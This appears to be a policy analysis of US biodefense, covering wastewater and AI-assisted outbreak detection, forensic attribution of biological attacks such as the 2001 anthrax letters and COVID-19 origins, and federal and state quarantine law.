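NBIC and BioWatch both survived the break-up of the DHS office that ran them, but different parts of the department now run them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) moves NBIC to the Secretary's office with $24.0 million. FEMA receives $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program", apparently the BioWatch budget. Detection research went to a third part of the department, so the people who might develop a successor to BioWatch do not work for the agency that operates it.

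The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows that the old office had shrunk from 200 staff to 137 by March 2026, before Congress divided it. The administration's 2027 budget request would move NBIC again, to the department's cybersecurity agency. Even specialists find these changes hard to follow. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still listed the dismantled office among those HHS should keep in regular contact with.

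CDC's main systems are also still in place. In April 2026 its officials gave GAO a list of 11 systems they considered critical, including the emergency department, wastewater and airport programmes. GAO did not assess how complete or capable these systems were, so the list does not show how well they have run since CDC's staff cuts in 2025. Some related work has weakened. GAO's experts warned that reduced surveillance abroad could give the country less warning before a disease arrives. Three federal agencies also paused a planned working group on the surveillance of diseases that pass between animals and people so they could deal with the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly moving north through Mexico.

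### What twelve days are worth

If infections double every four days, they double three times in twelve days, so a government that acts twelve days earlier faces one eighth as many infections when it starts. At that rate, an outbreak that begins with one infected person reaches 128 infections after 28 days and 1,024 after 40. Health workers might trace the contacts of 128 people, but they would struggle with 1,024.

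If infections double every *d* days, acting *t* days sooner divides the number of infections at the start of the response by 2^(t/d). This assumes that the disease passes from person to person, that growth is steady, that nobody changes their behaviour before the government acts, and that officials use all the time they gain.

Each assumption can fail. With a doubling time of eight days, acting twelve days sooner cuts the starting number to about 35%, not 12.5%. Very small outbreaks grow erratically, and some die out. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so cases do not double. Early warning still matters a great deal after an anthrax release because it allows people to get antibiotics before they fall ill.

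Early signals also tend to be weak. Officials might act at once on full hospital wards but spend a week confirming a trace in sewage. That would cut the twelve-day lead to five days, and the response would start with about 42% as many infections as one prompted by full wards. The published lead for wastewater is only four to seven days, which would cut the starting number to between 30% and 50%. That figure comes from COVID-19, after laboratories had a test for the virus, so it doesn't show how soon they would detect a virus that nobody had described.

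If the response only slows the spread, the epidemic may reach much the same size somewhat later, so starting with an eighth of the infections would not necessarily mean an eighth of the deaths. The delay still helps hospitals and vaccine makers. The gain is largest when an early response would make the outbreak shrink but a later one would not.

### A permanent early-warning system

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose replacing the present patchwork with a system that runs all the time. The White House would first set national requirements, which Congress would then put into law:

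- **Coverage and speed.** The rules would state what share of the population environmental monitoring must reach, and how late a detection may come relative to the first clinical cases. There are no agreed national figures for either today.
- **Laboratories.** Long-term contracts with private laboratories would provide next-day sequencing of priority samples at sites covering 80% of the population within five years. The government would negotiate extra capacity before an emergency.
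- **Data.** Federal, state and private systems would have to use common standards, and agencies would report on their performance.
- **Money.** A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would receive mandatory funding outside the annual budget contest. It would match state and local spending, support contracts of five to ten years, and release more money automatically when an outbreak crossed a set threshold.

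Government would set the requirements, and companies would compete to build and run much of the system. The model is the National Reconnaissance Office, which relies heavily on contractors for the country's spy satellites.

The speed target is the most valuable part, because the 2022 biodefense plan has none for detection and Congress could hold an agency to this one. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would make the Department of War and HHS joint leads, which risks the confusion over responsibility that they criticise elsewhere. HHS should lead, with the military in support, since nearly all the data come from civilian hospitals, laboratories and sewage works.

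The proposal also contradicts itself. It recommends requirements that specify results and leave the methods open, but it also calls for metagenomic sequencing at every US wastewater site within five years. GAO's experts complained that existing wastewater sites are not always in the best places. Sequencing at major airports and a few dozen large cities would be a cheaper first step, and would show how much warning sequencing gives before anyone commits to doing it at every site.

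States might accept common data standards more readily if they kept control of their records. GAO's experts favour a federated system, in which each health department stores its own data and lets others analyse them under agreed rules. CDC says its current platform already works this way. Even with common standards, a state could decline to share its data, so federal funding would have to depend on participation.

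### Cost, privacy and false alarms

The federal government spent about $500 million on wastewater monitoring between 2021 and 2024. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say this built a system covering 47% of the population, but they also give a figure of 42%, which is closer to GAO's figure of 140 million people. With either percentage, the spending was roughly a dollar per year for each person covered. Expansion would cost more per person, because the large treatment plants are already covered and the remaining ones serve small towns. Sequencing also costs much more than PCR.

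Emergency money paid for the wastewater system, which has never had a permanent budget. A trust fund would provide one, which matters because no company will hire staff and equip laboratories for a contract that may end next year. But the fund could also protect bad programmes. BioWatch has lasted more than twenty years without proof that it works, even though Congress votes on its funding every year. Contracts from the fund should therefore require regular blind tests with harmless material, and end if a system keeps failing them.

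Metagenomic sequencing makes the privacy problem worse because it also picks up human DNA in sewage. A sample from a city of a million people reveals little about any one of them, but a sample from a prison, a ship or a single building might reveal more. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose requiring laboratories to remove human material where they can, delete human sequences from the data and limit what they keep. They also propose that an independent board review new uses.

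They would also forbid using the data for law enforcement or immigration enforcement unless a statute expressly allowed it, but elsewhere they want wastewater results to prompt police or intelligence action against attackers. Congress would have to write a narrow exception. It could let health officials tell the FBI that a dangerous organism has appeared in a city, while barring anyone from using the samples to identify individuals. If residents think the sewage programme is a police programme, their local governments may drop out of it.

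False alarms are the hardest of the three problems because attacks are so rare. If 1,500 wastewater sites each produced one result a week, there would be 78,000 results a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, officials would face 78 false alarms a year and, in most years, no attack, so they would soon learn to ignore the system.

A second sample or a different kind of data would catch most mistakes, but if infections double every four days, they would more than triple during a week's wait for the next sample. A sensible rule would match the response to the strength of the evidence. One odd result could trigger an immediate retest and a call to nearby hospitals, while closing schools would require confirmed patients.

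### What AI adds to detection

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that only AI could process the data from a national sequencing programme, and they are probably right, given how much data each sample yields. AI could learn what is normal at each site, flag genetic material that does not fit, and compare it with hospital visits or pharmacy sales. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also expects AI to find unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health data that agencies now keep separate.

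There is little evidence that AI gives earlier warning of an attack. CDC officials told GAO about Rosetta, a model that compares current genetic data with earlier years to find new or unusual strains, and a dashboard that uses AI to track school closures. They estimate that the dashboard will save $2 million a year, but that figure doesn't measure warning time. DHS has software that reads and labels news articles, blogs and scientific papers. *DHS Eyes AI-Driven Biosurveillance to Strengthen Early Warning and Threat Detection* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the department was still exploring how AI could improve its surveillance in June 2026.

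None of these accounts includes a measured gain in detection time or a false-alarm rate, though both would be fairly easy to obtain. An agency could give a model only the records from before a past outbreak, then count how many days sooner it raised the alarm and how often it raised a false one. The agency would have to make sure the model had not learned about the outbreak in training, and a good score on COVID-19 would not guarantee one on a new disease.

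AI also cannot supply data that a state has not sent or a laboratory has not collected. Where the data do exist, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require a person to review each AI alert before anyone made a consequential decision. This safeguard is sensible, provided someone is on duty day and night to review the alerts.

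## Who decides whether an outbreak was an attack, and who did it?

The FBI decides whether the United States investigates an outbreak as a possible attack, but no one is specifically assigned to decide who was responsible. In its 2024 blueprint, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found that the country had no formal process for deciding this and no agreed standards for evidence or the burden of proof.

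### Three questions and four standards of proof

Attribution covers three questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- **Was the event deliberate?** A threat, a contaminated letter or a cluster of cases that nature would not produce can answer this, sometimes within days.
- **Where did the agent come from?** It might be an animal, a patch of soil or one laboratory's stock. Genetic comparison helps most here, if scientists have something to compare the agent with.
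- **Who is responsible?** This takes evidence about people, such as who had access, what they bought and whom they told.

Investigators may learn whether a pathogen was engineered without learning whether it was released deliberately or who released it. A laboratory can release an engineered virus by accident, and an attacker can use an unmodified organism, so signs of engineering do not prove an attack and their absence does not rule one out.

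Doctors, prosecutors and intelligence analysts also need different amounts of certainty before they act. A doctor who suspects anthrax starts antibiotics before the test comes back, because a late prescription can be fatal and a needless one does little harm. A prosecutor has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence that a judge will admit. Intelligence analysts can give a judgement on much weaker evidence, but they attach a confidence level to it. "Low confidence" generally means the information is thin, fragmentary or doubtful.

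A president has no fixed standard of proof for responding to a suspected attack. Waiting for proof that would hold up in court might allow a second attack, while retaliating on a weak judgement could start a war with the wrong country. The government could at least write down how much proof each action needs. A suspicion would be enough to warn hospitals, but sanctions should need more proof, and military force more still.

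### Who investigates

| Body | Role in attribution | Main legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Judges whether a threat is credible; leads the criminal investigation | 18 USC 175 and 2332a; 28 CFR 0.85 | Depends on health agencies for patients' data and most early samples |
| National Bioforensic Analysis Center | Tests biological evidence | A 2004 presidential directive on biodefense | Few agencies use it |
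| CDC | Finds the cause, source and spread of the disease | 42 USC 241 and 247d | Usually needs a state's invitation; has no criminal powers |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect information on foreign programmes and plans | National Security Act (50 USC 3001 onward) | Secret evidence may be unusable in court |
| Department of War | Supports the FBI in an emergency; investigates threats to US forces | 10 USC 282 for help to the FBI | Troops can rarely make arrests or searches at home |

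The FBI's authority is clearest at the start. Under FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), only the FBI can lead the evaluation of whether a threat is credible. Officials treat every suspected criminal release as intentional until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI, determines otherwise. Meanwhile, HHS leads the medical response.

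According to the Commission, DHS owns the bioforensics laboratory, but the FBI manages it in practice and is the only agency that sends it samples. The Commission wants Congress to transfer the laboratory and its DHS funding to the FBI. The FBI would then own the laboratory it already runs. But a laboratory that answers to investigators can come under pressure to confirm their theory, and agencies that already avoid it might trust it even less. If Congress makes the transfer, it should also require outside scientists to review the laboratory's methods.

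The Department of War has the newest role. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that it leads the current administration's attribution work, under a policy that treats attribution as a way to deter attacks.

### Sharing patients and samples

Police and epidemiologists often need to ask a patient the same questions, such as where the person has been and who else was there. CDC's *Readiness and Response* describes how the 2001 anthrax attacks led CDC and the FBI to develop a protocol for joint criminal and epidemiological investigations, a book of techniques and a training course. In these investigations, the two sides plan interviews together and share findings as they go.

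FEMA's annex lists the information that health officials and the FBI should share with each other. Health officials supply patients' names and dates of birth, the likely times and places of exposure, laboratory results and reports of stolen antibiotics. The FBI supplies details of planned searches, likely targets and anything it knows about stolen equipment or the biological agent. The annex notes that the two sides generally exchange information only after confirming a crime or an outbreak, and says they need to start sooner.

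If health departments share patient interviews with the FBI early in an outbreak, patients who expect this may lie about drugs or immigration status, and their false answers could send epidemiologists to the wrong place. The departments should therefore agree with the FBI in advance on what they will pass on and what the FBI may use it for.

Samples cause sharper disputes because there may be very little material. Doctors need it to diagnose patients and developers need it to make vaccines, but some tests use it up. Prosecutors need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence from collection to trial. If the record has a gap, a defence lawyer can argue that somebody contaminated or swapped the sample. The first samples usually come from hospitals, where nobody yet suspects a crime, so the record may start late.

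Splitting each sample would settle many of these disputes. Investigators could seal one part as evidence while health laboratories use the rest, and everyone could share the genome sequence, since copying it uses up none of the sample. When a sample is too small to split, someone has to decide who gets it. The government has a protocol for bringing health, security and defence officials together in such cases, and National Security Council staff can activate it. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that no single authority oversees such protocols and that it is unclear whether agencies still practise them. They want Congress to put this one into law and officials to rehearse, in regular exercises, the choice between treating patients quickly and preserving evidence.

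### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores, and possibly a fifth. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases between 4 October and 20 November. Eleven people had inhaled the spores, five of whom died, and the other eleven had skin infections. Health officials opened the investigation, but the FBI soon took over. Once the letters turned up, nobody doubted that the event was deliberate, because some mentioned anthrax and others told the reader to take penicillin.

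Finding the sender was much harder. The Commission describes a nine-year investigation in which the task force interviewed 10,000 witnesses, took 5,730 environmental samples and looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects.

The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which a limited number of laboratories used for research. This suggested that they came from a laboratory, but the strain alone could not identify which one. When scientists grew colonies from the spores in the letters, a few looked different from the rest. These came from rare mutants, and the mix of mutants could help match the spores to their source. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to one flask, RMR-1029, at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick.

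Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute, was in charge of the flask, but more than a hundred other people could have had access to its contents. The FBI relied on Ivins's laboratory hours, emails and behaviour to single him out. The investigation had already gone badly wrong once. In 2002 the Attorney General publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". The government cleared Hatfill in 2008 and paid a settlement worth $5.8 million.

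Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no jury heard the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

The FBI asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to review the science in 2008, seven years into the investigation. The Academies announced the main finding under the title *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask. But the FBI had not ruled out other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately in another culture, so the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed.

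This finding does not clear Ivins, because the committee reviewed only the science, not the rest of the case. Conditions for genetic analysis were very good, since the FBI had the actual weapon, a well-studied bacterium and the legal power to demand samples from American laboratories, but the science alone still could not establish the source.

### COVID-19

Investigators of COVID-19 have had none of those advantages. There was no letter, and the earliest cases, samples and laboratory records were in China. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the World Health Organization's attempts to get early data and samples from China as largely unsuccessful.

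US intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus that causes COVID-19 as a weapon. They disagree about whether it first infected people through animals or a laboratory accident. By April 2024, according to the Commission, four of the eight agencies involved favoured a natural origin with low confidence. The Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, the FBI favoured one with moderate confidence, and two agencies were undecided. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence.

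The Commission calls this disjointed analysis. Better coordination might have produced a single document, but it could not have supplied the missing samples. When most agencies have low confidence, a split among them accurately reflects the poor evidence and is more useful to a president than a forced agreement.

Politicians have been less cautious. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a government web page, presents a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin, with far more confidence than the agencies had stated. In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released declassified documents. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports her claim that the documents show Anthony Fauci, formerly a leading US infectious disease official, influencing the agencies' assessments. Undue influence on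 analysts would be serious, but proof of it would not show where the virus came from.

### Software that searches for engineering

When scientists insert a gene into an organism, they may leave traces, such as a sequence from an unrelated species or DNA that laboratories commonly use to move genes. Software can search a genome for these traces and compare it with the genomes of natural relatives. This is less reliable when a change is very small or when similar changes occur naturally, as when bacteria swap genes or influenza viruses mix their genomes.

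The largest US effort to detect engineered organisms was Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX), a six-year programme funded by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research agency. Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023) describes how national laboratories and USDA made nearly 200 organisms with harmless modifications and sent them, along with natural ones, to the competing teams as blind samples. Some changes were large and some affected a single letter of DNA. By the final round, the teams had to find engineered organisms in mixtures, soil and the gut contents of cows and mice.

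IARPA wanted tools that would detect 90% of engineered organisms and correctly identify 99% of natural ones. The individual computer models detected between 55% and 70% of the engineered organisms. A combination of them met the target for natural organisms, but detected only about 72% of the engineered ones.

*Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) describes GUARDIAN, one of the FELIX systems, in more detail. GUARDIAN runs several detection programs and keeps a finding only if at least two agree. In a blind test on 100 samples, it detected 37 of the 60 with inserted DNA and wrongly flagged two of the other 40. Without the agreement rule, it would have flagged most of the natural samples. Human experts caught slightly more insertions but raised more false alarms, and they took five days, while GUARDIAN took under two hours.

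Most of GUARDIAN's misses involved short insertions. The figures exclude smaller edits, which GUARDIAN could not reliably tell from natural variation. The test also provides little evidence about how well GUARDIAN would detect an engineered pandemic virus, because only one of the 60 samples was an engineered virus. GUARDIAN missed that sample, which was influenza.

A positive result is more reliable when investigators already had reason to suspect the sample. Suppose one in every hundred samples is engineered. Out of 10,000 samples, software with the combined FELIX scores would correctly flag 72 and wrongly flag 99, so only 42% of its alarms would be right. If investigators tested only suspicious samples, and half of those were engineered, about 99% of the alarms would be right. The software is therefore useful for checking suspicions once an investigation is under way, but its alarms alone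 are a poor basis for opening one.

### Naming the laboratory

A different kind of model predicts which laboratory built a piece of DNA. Researchers have favourite components and usual ways of joining them, and a model can learn these habits from labelled examples. In a 2020 competition described by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of the sequences. PlasmidGPT, published in 2026, was trained on more than 153,000 sequences and can also recognise patterns linked to particular laboratories.

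These results come from plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use as everyday tools and deposit in public collections. Plasmids are very different from pathogens, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms are largely absent from the collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering these laboratories would take datasets ten to a hundred times larger. Adler and colleagues add that such models have effectively assumed that the DNA was engineered.

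An accuracy of 81.9% also means that the top answer was wrong nearly one time in five, even though the right laboratory was among the options. If the laboratory responsible is missing from the data, a model that has to pick one will pick an innocent one. Even a correct match may mislead, because former students take a laboratory's habits with them and other scientists reuse its plasmids. The top match is a reason to investigate further, but an accusation should never rest on it alone.

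### AI-designed agents and digital records

AI may make both kinds of software less useful. If a design tool writes a whole sequence and a company synthesises it, the sequence may lack the joins a scientist leaves when moving genes by hand. Thousands of people may use the same tool, so any pattern it leaves would help identify the tool but not the laboratory. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI could also hide a laboratory's identifying traits. They describe research on identifying laboratory-made or AI-made agents as at an early stage, so the FELIX scores may not hold for AI-designed agents.

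The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense proposes that design tools watermark their output. Some laboratories already write identifying sequences into the organisms they make. The Commission also wants investment in tools that record where a sequence came from and how it has changed. A watermark would help honest users prove what they made. It would be less useful against an attacker, who could choose a tool that doesn't add one or alter an open-weight tool. Even a watermark that survived would identify only the tool, unless the developer also kept a record of who used it.

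Ordinary business records may be more valuable. Once the FBI had the pathogen's genome, it could ask DNA suppliers whether anyone had ordered matching pieces. An order placed before scientists had published the genome would be hard to explain innocently. Approved suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, which is longer than the FBI took to identify Ivins. Logs from AI companies and automated laboratories could provide further evidence.

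Such records can be incomplete or misleading. Suppliers outside the scheme may keep none, open-weight models may leave no logs, and an attacker may use a stolen account. Many scientists also order pieces of dangerous viruses for legitimate reasons. But the records are independent of the genetic evidence, so a match between an order, a chat log and a sample would be far stronger evidence than any of them alone.

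### A standing capability and a reference library

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to turn FELIX from research into a permanent operational service. The service would have a national library of engineering signatures from laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens, and links to police and intelligence databases. They also want the country to collect samples routinely, under chain-of-custody rules, to give investigators a baseline.

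The permanent service is worth funding because skills and software decay without use, and problems such as samples in the wrong format should be found before an outbreak. The Atlantic Council likewise called in 2026 for a stronger FBI capacity to investigate biological incidents. However, FELIX's scores do not justify presenting such a service as a finished detector. It should begin with repeated blind testing, with many more viruses and with harmless AI-designed sequences.

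The library is a harder case. American laboratories could supply data as a condition of funding or registration, and friendly countries might join, but a secret weapons programme would not. The library would therefore contain data mostly from cooperative laboratories, and any false matches would implicate them. It would also hold sensitive details of work on dangerous organisms, which could help attackers if stolen.

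Linking it to police files adds another danger. Once a computer has produced a name, investigators may start to read everything else about that person as confirmation. Hatfill's case shows that this can happen without any software. Several rules would reduce the risk:

- The software must be able to answer "none of these", and analysts must report how often it is wrong on comparable samples.
- Scientists who do not know the suspect's name should repeat the analysis with a different method.
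- Officials should not name a person or a country publicly on genetic evidence alone.

Even a correct finding may fail to convince other governments. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim rested largely on one informant, who later admitted making it up. Governments that remember this are unlikely to accept an accusation based on secret intelligence and an algorithm they cannot inspect, especially if Washington has already expressed more confidence about the origin of COVID-19 than its own intelligence agencies had.

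An international investigation would carry more weight than a national one. The UN Secretary-General has had a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks since 1987, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that nobody has ever used it for a biological one. It has no standing technical capacity for biological investigations, and its rules suit apparent attacks better than outbreaks of unknown origin. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to help pay for that capacity and the United States to work with WHO again on sharing data. Neither step would force a hostile government to admit inspectors. If the United States has samples, it could send portions to laboratories in several countries and publish the methods so that other governments could check the result.

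## Who has the legal power to contain an outbreak?

Most of the power to contain an outbreak belongs to the states. A state or local health officer can order a sick person to stay home, and a governor can usually close schools and businesses. Federal quarantine power covers people who arrive from abroad or move between states, and a president does not gain the states' powers by declaring an emergency. Since COVID-19, about half the states have limited their own officials' powers.

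### The measures and who orders them

In most states a health officer can order isolation for people who are ill or quarantine for people who have been exposed, and the police can enforce either order. Neither order helps against a disease that does not spread between people, so after an anthrax release officials would instead close contaminated buildings and hand out antibiotics.

States, cities and school boards also decide on closures and masks. The federal government sets limits on international travel. A state can restrict travellers from other states, but the Constitution protects movement between states, so a judge would expect a good reason.

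Cleaning indoor air does not require orders to individuals. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne germs, including a designed virus that nobody has identified yet. But no federal agency has general authority over the air inside buildings. State and local building codes set minimum ventilation rates, mostly for comfort and odour control. In 2023 ASHRAE, an engineering society whose standards many codes follow, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but it is voluntary unless a code adopts it. Owners also need years to refit buildings, so a government has to start this work before an attack.

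### Federal quarantine power

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act (42 USC 264) lets HHS make and enforce rules to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. CDC carries out most of this work. It can issue an isolation or quarantine order when it suspects or identifies a "quarantinable" disease, according to the National Academies.

The president sets the list of quarantinable diseases by executive order. It includes smallpox, plague, Ebola and some broad categories, such as severe acute respiratory syndromes. A designed virus that attacked the lungs would probably fit one of these categories, but one that attacked the nerves might not. The president could add such a virus to the list in a day, but until then CDC could not lawfully detain anyone for it.

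Inside a state, CDC can detain an infected person only if that person is about to cross a state line or is likely to infect others who will. Federal officials may also help a state that asks, or one whose own efforts are not enough to stop the disease (Cole 2020, *Federal and State Quarantine and Isolation Authority*). CDC has no police force, so it would need help from the state or other federal agencies to enforce a large quarantine.

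Two outbreaks in 2026 showed how officials use these powers. In May, 18 Americans came home from the cruise ship *Hondius* after an outbreak of Andes virus had killed three people. Andes virus is a hantavirus that can occasionally pass between people. Michigan Public's *White House response to hantavirus and Ebola contrasts with COVID criticisms* (2026) reports that officials first described the passengers' stay in a federally funded quarantine unit in Nebraska as voluntary. CDC then issued orders to keep two of them there (CDC, 2026). Such orders are rare, and AP's *US health officials order quarantine for 2 passengers from cruise ship* (2026) notes that the government can enforce them with fines and prison time.

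One passenger, Angela Perryman, challenged the order. ABC News' *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine* (2026) reports that federal officials would let passengers go home only if their states agreed to daily visits and round-the-clock surveillance. Florida refused and offered a daily temperature and symptom check instead. Michael Bell, the CDC doctor who oversaw the medical review, recommended in June that Perryman go home. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed an order to keep her in Nebraska anyway, although she had gone five weeks without symptoms.

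Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped shape the federal quarantine rules, thought the government's case was "very strong" in May, according to Michigan Public's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026). By June he called the American passenger's detention "an egregious violation" of her rights. The two opinions are compatible, because by June she had a safe alternative to detention and a medical review in her favour. The last eight passengers left quarantine after 42 days, according to ABC News' *Quarantine comes to an end* (2026).

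The other outbreak was Ebola in central and east Africa. Section 362 of the same act lets the government suspend entry from places with a dangerous disease. CDC's *Order Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons From Countries* (2026) suspended entry from those places for 30 days and removed an exemption for lawful permanent residents. CDC (2026) continued the suspension in July.

These orders do not apply to US citizens. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC and DHS announce enhanced travel screening due to Ebola* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security could bar citizens from boarding flights until 21 days after they left the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Seven American aid workers spent their quarantine at a US facility in Kenya. This is much like a quarantine order, except that the person is far from an American court. In October CDC also began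 to require a signed travel attestation from citizens, foreign travellers and flight crews, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC orders Ebola travel attestations for US flights* (2026).

### What each declaration unlocks

Federal officials can make several kinds of emergency declaration, which mostly release money, staff and waivers rather than grant sweeping powers over the public.

| Declaration | Who decides | Trigger | Duration | What it unlocks | Main limits |
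|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency (section 319; 42 USC 247d) | HHS secretary | A disease or disorder that presents an emergency, including a bioterrorist attack | 90 days, renewable | Grants, contracts and investigations; temporary use of some state staff | Adds no quarantine power; Congress has usually left its emergency fund almost empty |
| Stafford Act emergency (42 USC 5191) | President, usually at a governor's request | Any occasion when the president finds that states need federal help | No fixed term | FEMA money and coordination; help from other agencies | President must report to Congress if spending passes $5 million |
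| Stafford Act major disaster (42 USC 5170) | President, at a governor's request | A natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause | No fixed term | Wider aid to states and households | A silent release may not fit the definition |
| National emergency (50 USC 1621) | President | The statute gives no definition | One year, renewable; Congress can end it by law | Powers in other statutes that the president names | Creates no powers of its own |
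| Military help with a weapon of mass destruction (10 USC 282) | Secretary of War, at the Attorney General's request | Both find that an emergency exists | While the emergency lasts | Specialist staff and equipment for the criminal investigation | Troops can rarely arrest or search; the help must not harm military readiness |

Officials often need more than one emergency declaration. HHS declared a public health emergency for COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, but it could not waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules for hospitals until the president also declared an emergency on 13 March. Emergency authorisation of drugs has its own legal trigger, and so does the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry.

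The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. President Trump approved major disaster declarations for every state during COVID-19 on the basis that an epidemic is a natural catastrophe, but the deliberate release of a designed virus would not fit the definition. A president could still declare a Stafford Act emergency, which has much looser criteria, but some aid for households and rebuilding requires a major disaster declaration. Congress could close this gap by adding biological incidents "regardless of cause" to the definition.

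The Posse Comitatus Act bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. *Federal and State Quarantine and Isolation Authority* (Swendiman and Elsea, 2007) examines whether the act would limit the military's role in a quarantine. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, so a governor would have more freedom than the president to put troops at a roadblock.

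### What the courts allow

The leading case on state powers is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination. The justices accepted that a state may restrict liberty to protect health, but not in an arbitrary or oppressive way.

A federal court in San Francisco had struck down one such measure five years earlier. City officials had drawn a plague quarantine around Chinatown to include Chinese homes but exclude those of their white neighbours. The judge in *Jew Ho v. Williamson* found this discriminatory and also thought that shutting so many people in together would spread the plague.

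Judges became less deferential during COVID-19. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused to block California's limits on church services. In November, after a new justice had joined, it blocked New York's limits because the state had treated some businesses better than places of worship.

The most important ruling on federal power is *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*, from August 2021. CDC had banned evictions in most of the country, reasoning that evicted tenants would move and spread the virus. It relied on section 361, which allows "other measures" after a list that includes inspection, fumigation and disinfection. Six justices found that an eviction ban was nothing like the measures on the list, and that Congress would have to grant such a broad power clearly.

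Two months earlier, a federal judge had turned CDC's COVID-19 rules for cruise ships into recommendations in Florida. *All Hands on Deck*, a law review article, reports that cruise companies kept following the rules anyway. That is encouraging, but many other businesses would lack the strong commercial reasons that cruise companies have to avoid another outbreak. Another Florida judge struck down CDC's mask rule for planes and trains in 2022, though an appeals court threw out that ruling because the mask rule had expired.

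CDC's power to detain an infected traveller is fairly secure, because the statute names it. A national order to close businesses or filter the air in offices would face the same legal objection as CDC's eviction ban. *All Hands on Deck* suggests amending section 361. Congress could list the measures CDC may order nationally and set a time limit on each. This would help more than another general grant of power, which judges might read narrowly.

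### State laws since COVID-19

In *The Quarantine Powers We Gutted After COVID*, the physician Gounder counts 26 states that permanently weakened their public health authority. In Ohio, the legislature can cancel a health order by passing a resolution. In Indiana, elected county officials must approve local health rules that are stricter than the governor's. Other states have banned particular measures, such as mask mandates.

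Some of these laws are defensible. Health officers are usually appointed, and in 2020 some closed businesses and schools for months under statutes meant for short emergencies. A law that lets officials act at once but makes the legislature vote after 30 days would not slow the first response to an attack. Banning a measure is much more dangerous, because legislators cannot know which measure the next pathogen will require. Gounder's main point is that the new laws apply to every future outbreak, not just COVID-19.

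Kansas provides one of the few direct comparisons of what happens when a state limits such an order. A June 2020 law let counties opt out of the governor's mask requirement. Researchers from the state and CDC found that by late August the rate of new cases had fallen by 6% in the 24 counties with a mask rule and had doubled in the 81 without one. But the counties that opted out were mostly rural and had started from a much lower rate, so their cases may have risen because the virus reached them later. The effects of the 2021 laws are even harder to judge, because many of the laws began as states were lifting restrictions anyway and there has been no epidemic on the scale of COVID-19 since.

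### How well containment works

The evidence for the measures themselves is better, though most of it comes from COVID-19. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner et al., 2021) compared 41 countries in early 2020 and estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people cut transmission by about 42%, closing schools and universities by about 38%, and closing most non-essential businesses by about 27%. A stay-at-home order on top of these added only about 13%. The ranges around these figures are wide, and the effects are hard to separate because governments often imposed several measures within days of each other and frightened people were already staying at home.

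In a large randomised trial, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in about 300 villages in Bangladesh and compared the results with those in a similar number of other villages. Mask use rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The trial measured the effect of encouraging masks, so it shows little about what would happen if nearly everyone wore a good respirator.

The evidence on indoor air is promising but weaker. In Georgia, elementary schools that had improved their ventilation reported 39% fewer COVID-19 cases than schools that had not. This was a survey rather than a trial, so other precautions at those schools may explain some of the difference. Still, improving indoor air doesn't restrict anyone, and it would also reduce ordinary winter illness.

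Travel limits mostly delay an outbreak's spread. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left. It did more for other countries, cutting their imported cases by almost 80% for some weeks.

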